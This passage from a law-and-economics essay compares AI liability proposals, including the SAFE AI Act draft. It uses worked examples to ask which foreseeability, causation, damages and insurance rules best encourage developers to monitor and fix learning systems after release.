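Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy announced their plans for the SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a discussion draft by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and would not override stronger state laws.

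An action can be unintended and still foreseeable, since a company may expect its model to misbehave occasionally. If the draft makes developers liable for every unintended action, it creates strict liability, and a claimant need not prove what the developer should have foreseen. If it makes them liable only for failing to take reasonable steps, foreseeability still matters in deciding whether they breached their duty. Even under strict liability, American courts usually assume that a statute keeps the ordinary limit of proximate cause unless Congress says otherwise. Foreseeability would therefore still matter in deciding proximate cause unless the final text clearly excluded it.

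The word "unintended" suits learned behaviour, because a developer rarely intends what its system picks up by accident. Its application is less clear when a user intends the harm, as when a criminal uses CodeBot to destroy a hospital's records without the developer intending it. The bill would work better for such victims if only the developer's intention counted. The bill is also limited to third parties. These include the hospital and the heart patient, but a teenager who talks to a chatbot is its user and might have to rely on other law.

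### The proposals compared

The table includes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement and the SAFE AI Act draft for comparison. Where an author does not discuss change after release, the last column gives the most likely result of the proposal.

| Proposal | What it keeps of foreseeability | What it takes from risk creation | Change after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abungu | One broad category at the duty stage; the ordinary tests for breach and proximate cause | Developers answer for unpredictability they chose to create | Learning is a design choice, but heavy fine-tuning may excuse the developer |
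| Rane | The whole test, with presumptions that the developer must rebut | A presumption against uses with a significant chance of harm | New review for a new use; no clear rule for a new version |
| Herbosch | The category of harm must be foreseeable | Relying on an imperfect system counts as taking a risk | Developers keep logs; bad training data may be a manufacturing defect |
| Weil | The general risk must be foreseeable | Strict liability for dangerous systems, and punitive damages for risks nobody could pay for | Strict liability applies whenever the danger arose |
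| Ramakrishnan | The ordinary limit at proximate cause; no separate proof of foresight to reach the jury on breach | Little, since a malfunction is evidence of carelessness | The rule applies to behaviour on the day of the harm |
| Abraham and Sharkey | Varies with the type of AI or harm | Strict liability in some settings | May move a system from one set of rules to another |
| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce | A developer may owe no duty for unforeseeable outputs | Nothing | A developer that sees how people use its model can foresee more |
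| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably the limit at proximate cause, and possibly more | Liability for the model's unintended actions | Covers learned behaviour that the developer did not intend |

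## Which test gives the better incentive to invest in alignment

Proposals for AI liability differ in who would win a lawsuit and in how much a developer gains by preventing the harm. To compare rules, economists add the cost of precautions to the expected cost of the harm that remains. They then check whether a company that minimises its own costs under a rule would also minimise that total. Shavell (2002) gives an example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. An accident costing 100 has a 15% chance of happening if nobody takes care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. The totals are 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best, although high care would prevent more accidents. A rule could therefore make a company spend too much on alignment. Shavell leaves fairness out of these calculations for convenience, so they cannot show who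 deserves to bear a loss.

### How far liability should reach

Shavell (1980), in *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability*, examined how the range of accidents an injurer must pay for affects the care it takes. According to Ben-Shahar's account of the results, an injurer under strict liability takes the right amount of care as long as it must pay for every accident its care could have prevented. If the law excludes some of those accidents, the injurer ignores part of the benefit of care and takes too little.

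Making the injurer pay for accidents that no care could have prevented does not increase care, because extra care would not reduce the payments. But this kind of liability, which Shavell called "crushing", may discourage the activity. A car maker that had to pay for accidents caused by bad roads would not build safer cars as a result, but it might build fewer cars.

Under negligence, a careful injurer pays no damages, however broad the scope of liability. Broadening liability therefore does little harm if courts set and apply the standard of care correctly. But narrowing liability can reduce care, because an injurer who skips a precaution then expects to pay less in damages.

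These results suggest that, if the main goal is to get developers to spend more on alignment, a test that is too narrow is a bigger concern than one that is too broad. But the legal scholar Marcel Kahan showed that a broad test can lead to excessive precaution when courts make mistakes. Suppose a stadium should have a ten-foot fence and its owner builds a nine-foot one. Under the but-for test, the owner pays only for damage from balls that cross between nine and ten feet, since higher balls would have cleared a proper fence too. If the owner had to pay for every ball that cleared the fence, even a small disagreement with the court about the right height could be very expensive, so the owner might build a twelve-foot fence to be safe.

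### Harm that nobody expected

The main economic argument for the foreseeability test comes from Calabresi. The threat of liability cannot deter people from causing a harm they think has no chance of happening, because the damages they expect to pay for it are zero. Shavell extended this to harms whose small probability people badly underestimate, where the threat changes behaviour so little that it may not justify the cost of the lawsuits. Most economists who have written about *Palsgraf* approve of the result for this reason. The railway guards did not know that the package held fireworks, so making the railway pay would not have made them more careful.

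The usual reply is that people can know an activity is risky without being able to list the risks. Ben-Shahar gives the example of handing a loaded gun to a child, which is dangerous in some obvious ways and many that nobody would think of. Liability for the unexpected accidents still discourages people from handing over the gun.

The developer of a learning system often faces many risks that are individually small but large in total. Suppose the system could fail in 200 ways, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing $100 million of harm. No engineer would predict any particular failure, but the chance that at least one will happen is nearly 10%, and the expected harm is $10 million. If courts excuse each failure as unforeseeable, the developer can ignore the whole $10 million.

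Shavell (2005) adds in *Liability for Accidents* that excusing unforeseen accidents gives people less reason to inform themselves. He also notes that any accident looks unlikely when described in enough detail, so consistently excusing unlikely accidents would end liability altogether.

Economists disagree about liability for risks that were unknown to everyone. Faure, Visscher and Weber, in *Liability for Unknown Risks*, report Schäfer and Ott's view that such liability cannot improve care, because nobody can base a precaution on a risk they do not know about. It may only frighten companies away from the activity. This view seems too strong for software. A developer can limit an agent's permissions, keep old versions and require human approval for irreversible actions. These precautions reduce the harm from faults that nobody has yet identified.

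What a company can foresee also depends on how much it spends on looking. Ben-Shahar therefore suggests replacing unforeseeability with "expensive foreseeability", which would exclude only risks that are too costly to anticipate. In Hand's formula, the court would add the cost of finding out about a danger to the cost of guarding against it:

cost of foresight + cost of precaution < expected harm avoided

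If an investigation would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent, the company should have investigated, however surprising the danger was. This is a better rule for new technology than one that depends on what the industry already knows. But a court has to estimate what the investigation would have cost and what it was likely to find.

### A developer deciding whether to monitor

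This example uses invented figures to show how the rules affect a developer's spending. Suppose a developer expects its system to pick up a fault from users but does not know what the fault will be. The fault has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Monitoring costs $3 million and has a 50% chance of finding the fault, in which case a $1 million repair cuts the risk of harm to 2%.

The expected cost of monitoring and repair is $3.5 million, because the developer pays for the repair only half the time. The average risk falls from 10% to 6%, which avoids $4 million of expected harm, so monitoring is worthwhile by only $0.5 million. Under a negligence rule, if courts regard monitoring as reasonable care, a developer that monitors and makes any necessary repair pays no damages.

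If liability covers only harm that the developer specifically foresaw, the developer spends nothing, because it did not foresee this one.

If courts ask only whether the general category of harm was foreseeable, claimants can satisfy the foreseeability test. But they must still prove that monitoring would probably have prevented their injury. Because monitoring would have prevented only 40% of such harms, they lose, and the developer again spends nothing. "Expensive foreseeability" has the same result, because it does not change what claimants must prove about causation. Section 30 of the Restatement does not help them either, because it limits liability only after they have proved factual cause.

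The developer does monitor if courts accept increased risk in place of proof of cause and reduce the damages in proportion, as the House of Lords did in *Barker*. It then pays $40 million if the harm happens, which is an expected $4 million, so monitoring is cheaper. This does not depend on the particular figures. If r₁ is the risk without the precaution, r₀ the risk with it and H the harm, the expected payment is

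r₁ × [(r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₁] × H = (r₁ − r₀) × H

which is exactly the expected harm that the precaution would avoid. Shavell derives a similar result for strict liability when an injury may have come from another source.

Full damages for increased risk also make monitoring financially worthwhile, because a developer that does not monitor then expects to pay $10 million. The table gives this expected payment under each rule, in millions of dollars. The last column is for a developer that can pay only $30 million.

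| Rule | Monitoring finds 50% of faults | Monitoring finds 70% of faults | 50% of faults, assets of $30m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only specifically foreseen harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreseeable category, with cause more likely than not | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Increased risk, proportionate damages | 4 | 5.6 | 3 |
| Increased risk, full damages | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| *Cost of monitoring and repair* | *3.5* | *3.7* | *3.5* |

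If monitoring finds 70% of faults, it prevents 56% of the harms, so claimants can prove causation and the category reading works as well. But under that reading, the developer's expected payment jumps from nothing to $10 million once detection passes 62.5%, which would give developers a reason not to invent monitoring tools good enough to make them liable. Under proportionate damages, the expected payment rises gradually as the tools improve.

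Economists call the difficulty below the threshold "recurring misses", as Ben-Shahar notes, because liability misses the same injurer every time.

In this example, the risk-creation rule has an advantage over the category reading because it makes proof easier and damages proportionate, not because it ignores foresight. A court could keep the foreseeability test, describe the harm broadly and still award 40% of the loss. Dropping foreseeability would matter only if the category of harm itself was new. Even then, the claimant would have to show that the developer was careless, perhaps because it skipped a general precaution that was worth taking anyway.

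### Mistakes about cause and care

Proportionate damages make judgments less accurate. The legal scholar David Kaye argued that the ordinary threshold minimizes courts' errors. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a developer caused $100 million of harm. If it pays nothing, the expected error is $40 million. If it pays $40 million, there is a 40% chance that it pays $60 million too little and a 60% chance that it pays $40 million too much, so the expected error is $48 million. This is a reasonable objection for someone who wants each judgment to be fair. It matters less for deterrence, because the developer responds to what it expects to pay over all its cases.

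Proportionate damages also face practical objections. They allow more lawsuits against more defendants, and judges must estimate the exact probability that the defendant caused the harm instead of deciding only whether it exceeds one half. In the monitoring example, if a court put that probability at 30% instead of 40%, the expected payment would fall to $3 million and the developer would stop monitoring.

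Victims may also fail to sue, or may never discover what injured them. Shavell's version of the but-for test asks what would have happened without the whole activity. *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability* (Shavell, 2024) shows that, under these conditions, this test leads injurers to take care more often than the ordinary rule does.

If courts could tell which harms monitoring would have prevented, the developer in the example would face an expected $4 million in liability under the ordinary rule for failing to monitor. It would monitor only if it expected victims to sue successfully in at least 87.5% of cases (3.5 ÷ 4). Under Shavell's alternative, it would be liable for all the harm if it did not monitor, so a success rate of 35% would be enough (3.5 ÷ 10). This lower threshold is a considerable advantage when harm is hard to trace, as it often is with AI.

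Full damages are more harmful when courts demand too much care. Suppose a court wrongly thinks the developer should have bought an $8 million monitoring programme that finds 60% of faults. Including repairs, the programme would have an expected cost of $8.6 million and would reduce the risk to 5.2%. It would cost $5.1 million more than ordinary monitoring and prevent only $0.8 million more harm.

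Under full damages, a developer that keeps ordinary monitoring spends $3.5 million and expects to pay another $6 million in damages, so it would rather buy the programme for $8.6 million. Under proportionate damages, it expects to pay only $0.8 million for falling short of the court's standard, so it keeps ordinary monitoring. Shavell notes that companies often take more care than they should when they cannot be sure how a court will judge them, because a little extra care may save them from paying large damages.

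Courts have seen few cases about learning systems, so they could impose too much liability or too little. Too little seems the greater danger when injuries are scattered and victims cannot easily trace their cause. The case for proportionate damages is stronger after a single conspicuous accident, because victims will certainly sue and the court will judge fault with hindsight.

### Choosing not to look

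A developer that finds a fault is in a worse legal position than one that never looks. In the example, ignoring a known fault instead of making the $1 million repair raises the risk from 2% to 10%. If harm occurs, there is an 80% chance that the missing repair caused it, so claimants can prove causation. If the developer did not monitor, the chance is only 40% and claimants lose. Ignorance helps the developer with causation as well as foreseeability, which adds to Rane's complaint that developers have little incentive to look for dangers.

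Shavell studied this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to the summary by Faure and colleagues, research lets a company spend less on care if an activity turns out to be safer than people thought, and take more care and prevent harm if it turns out to be more dangerous. Under strict liability the company receives both benefits, because it bears the costs of both care and accidents. It therefore does research exactly when the research is worthwhile.

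Under negligence, a company's incentive to do research depends on what knowledge the court expects of it. If the company is liable for dangers it should have discovered, it again has enough reason to do worthwhile research. If it is liable only for dangers it knew about, it does too little. Good news from the research would save it money, but bad news would oblige it to spend more on care without reducing its liability, since it was not liable for the danger before it knew about it.

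Faure and colleagues conclude that courts should accept a state-of-the-art defence only when further research would have cost more than it was worth. A company could then be liable for a danger that no scientist had published, if the company could have discovered it cheaply, and a small business might be excused for not knowing about a published danger. Faure and colleagues would expect more knowledge from those who can acquire it more easily. When a developer hosts the system, that is usually the developer, which sees the logs from every customer, rather than a hospital that sees only its own.

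This depends on courts being able to tell which research was worth doing. The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein suggest a rule that may be easier to apply. It would hold a party liable for uncertainty about what caused a harm if that party created the uncertainty or had the best opportunity to prevent it. A developer that kept its logs and old versions would face the ordinary rules, while one that discarded them would be liable for the resulting uncertainty. This would put pressure on developers whose records are missing without relaxing the standard for proving causation in every case.

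None of these rules deals fully with research that other companies can copy. Suppose a new monitoring method would cost $9 million to invent and would prevent $4 million of harm at each of three developers. The method is worth inventing, but a developer that expects to save only $4 million won't pay for it alone. Ben-Shahar mentions suggestions that making whoever is best placed to do safety research fully liable might work better than dividing liability by share of causation. The developers could also pay for the research jointly or license the method to one another.

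### Withdrawing a faulty system

Monitoring is useful only if the developer acts on what it finds, and liability can discourage the developer from acting. Ben-Shahar (2005) argues in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* that a recall can lead to more lawsuits, because past customers learn that the product may have injured them and juries become more willing to believe it did. Some people whose injuries had another cause may also sue and win. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company recalled it in 2001, but close to 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year.

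The effect is strongest when the product causes a common kind of harm. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a study linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A user who had suffered a heart attack could not easily tell whether Vioxx or a poor diet had caused it.

This can keep a dangerous product on sale, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI assistant is faulty. If it is, its past users have suffered $100 million of a certain kind of harm, of which the assistant caused $60 million, and future users will suffer the same if the company keeps selling it. Future sales are worth $20 million but would cause an expected $30 million of harm, so the company should withdraw the assistant.

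If the company keeps selling, it expects to pay $60 million for the harm the assistant causes to past and future users. Sales bring in $20 million, so it expects to lose $40 million overall. If it withdraws the assistant, all the injured past users sue successfully, and it expects to pay them $50 million. It therefore keeps selling.

In Ben-Shahar's model, withdrawal is best for everyone together if

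V < q × s × H

but the company withdraws the product only if

V < q × H × [s − a × (1 − s)]

Here V is the value of future sales, q is the chance of a fault, H is the harm among future users if there is a fault, s is the share of that harm due to the product, and a is the ratio of past sales to future sales. The gap between the two conditions grows with the number of past users. A developer has little to fear from withdrawing an update if it finds the fault within days, but much more to fear if it has ignored the fault for two years.

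The problem also discourages research, since a company that will not act on bad news has less reason to pay for research that might produce it. Ben-Shahar therefore rejects the New Jersey court's expectation in *Beshada* that wider liability would increase safety research. Ben-Shahar's conclusion depends on victims and courts being poorly informed. In the same model, strict liability gives the right incentives for both research and recalls if everyone can identify the cause of each injury.

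Proportionate damages would also help here. If each past user in the example recovered only 60% of the loss, withdrawal would cost the company an expected $30 million, less than the $40 million it loses by continuing. Ben-Shahar considers a similar reduction for earlier victims, combined with higher damages for later ones, but doubts that courts could reliably tell the two groups apart.

Unlike Merck, the developer of a hosted system can restore an old version overnight without telling anyone. Developers therefore have less to fear from withdrawing a version, but injured users may not learn what happened. A law requiring developers to report such incidents would inform those users, but might make some developers slower to withdraw. That risk would be smaller if claimants could not use a withdrawal as evidence of fault. The developer would still be liable for the original carelessness if they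 proved it with other evidence.

### Freezing a system to avoid liability

A developer can also avoid liability for learning after release by turning the learning off, which changes its level of activity rather than its level of care. In the monitoring example, careful learning costs $3.5 million and still leaves $6 million of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer does not pay for that harm, so it keeps the learning on if the learning earns more than $3.5 million. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm as well, so the learning must earn more than $9.5 million.

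Suppose learning earns the developer $7 million, and a frozen version would not have the fault. The developer lets the system keep learning under negligence and freezes it under strict liability. If users gain another $5 million that they do not pay for, learning is worth $12 million in total and freezing the system is a mistake. If users gain only $1 million, learning is worth $8 million and the system should be frozen, but the developer will not freeze it under negligence. None of the negligence rules in the table solves this second problem, because a careful developer pays nothing under any of them.

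A frozen system is not always safer. The prescription checker, for example, caused more injuries before its updates. Faure and colleagues discuss a similar worry about vaccines. A manufacturer may prefer paying for the known side effects of an old vaccine to releasing a safer one that might have unknown side effects. Others expect liability for unknown dangers to push manufacturers to develop safer products instead. Both effects are plausible, and theory does not show which is larger.

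Grady gives a further reason to limit liability for occasional lapses, which nobody can eliminate at a reasonable cost. If people had to pay for all the harm that followed from a lapse, they might replace a precaution they must keep repeating with a more durable one that costs too much. Freezing a system is a durable precaution, whereas a developer must repeat monitoring after every update. Full damages for any missed check could therefore lead a developer to freeze a useful system when regular monitoring would have been cheaper.

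### Dividing the cost between developer and deployer

Splitting damages between two parties can remove the incentive for either to act. Suppose a court awards proportionate damages for a failure to monitor but divides them equally between the developer and the hospital that used its system. Each expects to pay $2 million, so neither will spend $3.5 million on monitoring. Monitoring would be worthwhile for the developer only if it had to bear at least 87.5% of the damages. If the court awarded full damages instead, a half share would be enough to make monitoring worthwhile.

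Shavell shows that this is a general problem under strict liability. If two injurers make their decisions separately, each must face the whole loss to take the right amount of care, but together they normally pay it only once. If they act together, they face the whole loss as a group and the problem disappears.

The economists Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson suggested making each injurer pay for all the harm that would not have occurred without its actions, with any surplus going to the state. If two companies' mistakes were both necessary for a $100 million accident, each would pay $100 million. This would give both companies a strong incentive, but it would greatly change the law.

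A negligence test can avoid the problem if only one company was careless. If the developer alone could have monitored the learning, the hospital did nothing wrong and the developer should pay all the damages. Courts therefore need to ask who could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost before they ask how much each company contributed to it.

Each company's contribution is hard to calculate when their actions reinforce each other. Ben-Shahar gives the example of two fires that threaten a field. Alone, one has a 10% chance of destroying it and the other has a 20% chance, but together they have a 50% chance. Probability theory does not determine who should pay for the extra 20 percentage points. A careless update and careless use of the updated system could create the same problem, so a court that wants to prevent harm should divide liability in a way that gives both companies reason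 to take care.

Contracts can help, because a hospital may pay more for a safer system or insist that the developer cover certain losses. Shavell finds that if customers can see how risky each company's product is, competition gives companies enough reason to be careful even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, a company gains nothing by making its own product safer, and liability becomes necessary. Few hospitals can inspect what a developer's system is learning, and their patients do not choose the system. A contract that makes the hospital pay for the developer's mistakes would therefore usually weaken the developer's incentive to monitor the system.

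### Companies that cannot pay, and insurance

Liability cannot take more from a company than it has. If the developer in the example has $30 million, a 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $3 million. Monitoring and repair cost $3.5 million, so no rule in the table gives the developer enough reason to monitor. The increased-risk rules would do so only if it had more than $35 million. Under strict liability it would need more than $87.5 million, because monitoring would lower its chance of having to pay only from 10% to 6%.

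Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive if the insurer can check whether the developer monitors. Suppose an insurer covers the full $100 million. It expects to pay $4 million under proportionate damages, or $10 million under full damages, for a developer that does not monitor, and nothing for one that does. If premiums reflect this difference, the developer saves more than $3.5 million by monitoring. If the insurer cannot tell which developers monitor, it has to charge them all the same, and insurance removes the incentive.

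Insurers also need to estimate the risk, usually from past losses or a model of future ones. Faure and colleagues point out that insurers may have neither for unknown risks, though they can sometimes charge extra for the uncertainty. Faure and colleagues think it would generally be easier to insure potential victims directly, because the insurer would not also have to predict what courts will decide. But if hospitals bought this insurance and their insurers never sued the developer, the developer would have no reason to monitor.

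Developers could instead agree to share each other's losses, as companies facing nuclear and marine pollution risks do. They would need to know their relative contributions to the risk, but not the absolute probability of an accident. Each would also have a reason to check how carefully the others monitored their systems. A pool works best among companies with similar risks, but it might fail if they all built on the same model and the same fault appeared in all their systems at once.

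Faure and colleagues are particularly worried about changes in the law that apply to earlier conduct. An insurer that sold a policy under the old rule could not have charged for the new liability or required precautions against it. The change also comes too late to affect what the developer did. So if courts or legislators adopt a broader rule for learning systems, there is a good economic case for applying it only to later releases and updates.

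Another solution is to charge for risk before anyone suffers harm. A developer with $30 million could afford a $4 million penalty for not monitoring, but monitoring would cost it less. Some economists have proposed letting everyone exposed to a risk claim its expected cost immediately. Ben-Shahar notes that this would overpay people who escape injury and underpay those who are injured, and that few people would sue for such small sums. A regulator could impose the penalty more easily, or require the monitoring.

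Regulators can spread the cost of research across an industry, but they depend on companies for information and may give in to lobbying. Faure and colleagues therefore favour combining regulation with liability. For a small developer that could cause great harm, a duty to monitor and insure would do more than any change in the foreseeability test.

In some cases, the government may have to take over the liability. Manufacturers of a swine flu vaccine agreed to sell it only after the US government agreed to be sued in their place. That kept the vaccine available but removed the manufacturers' financial incentive to prevent injuries. A similar arrangement for AI developers would need regulation to provide that incentive.

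### Evidence from medical devices

These conclusions come from models and invented figures, but medical devices provide some evidence of how companies actually respond to liability. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, studied a sharp rise in the liability risk of American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. For example, if innovation fell by 20% in the affected group and rose by 5% in the other, the estimated effect would be a fall of 25 percentage points.

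Implant companies that depended on the suppliers' materials invented considerably less after the suppliers' risk increased, but patents for the polymers themselves did not change significantly. The design gives fairly good evidence that liability caused the fall, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits rather than a general rise in risk. They combined records of product liability suits with data on new products from leading medical device companies. After lawsuits, the defendants and other companies that made the same category of device became less likely to introduce new products. Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in the companies' patenting.

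Both studies support the worry that liability can reduce useful activity, but neither compares a foreseeability test with a risk-creation test. They measure new products and patents, not spending on safety. Some of the missing devices might have been dangerous, so the decline may have been partly a benefit. Continued patenting suggests that the companies had not given up on research, but it does not show that they were using it to make their products safer.

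The implant study is particularly relevant to companies that build products on someone else's model. A model supplier may earn little from hospitals and still face large claims if a hospital's system injures patients. If the supplier can be liable for any harm caused by what its customers build, it may stop supplying hospitals and keep selling to less risky businesses. Limiting its liability to harm that its own carelessness made more likely would give it less reason to stop supplying them.
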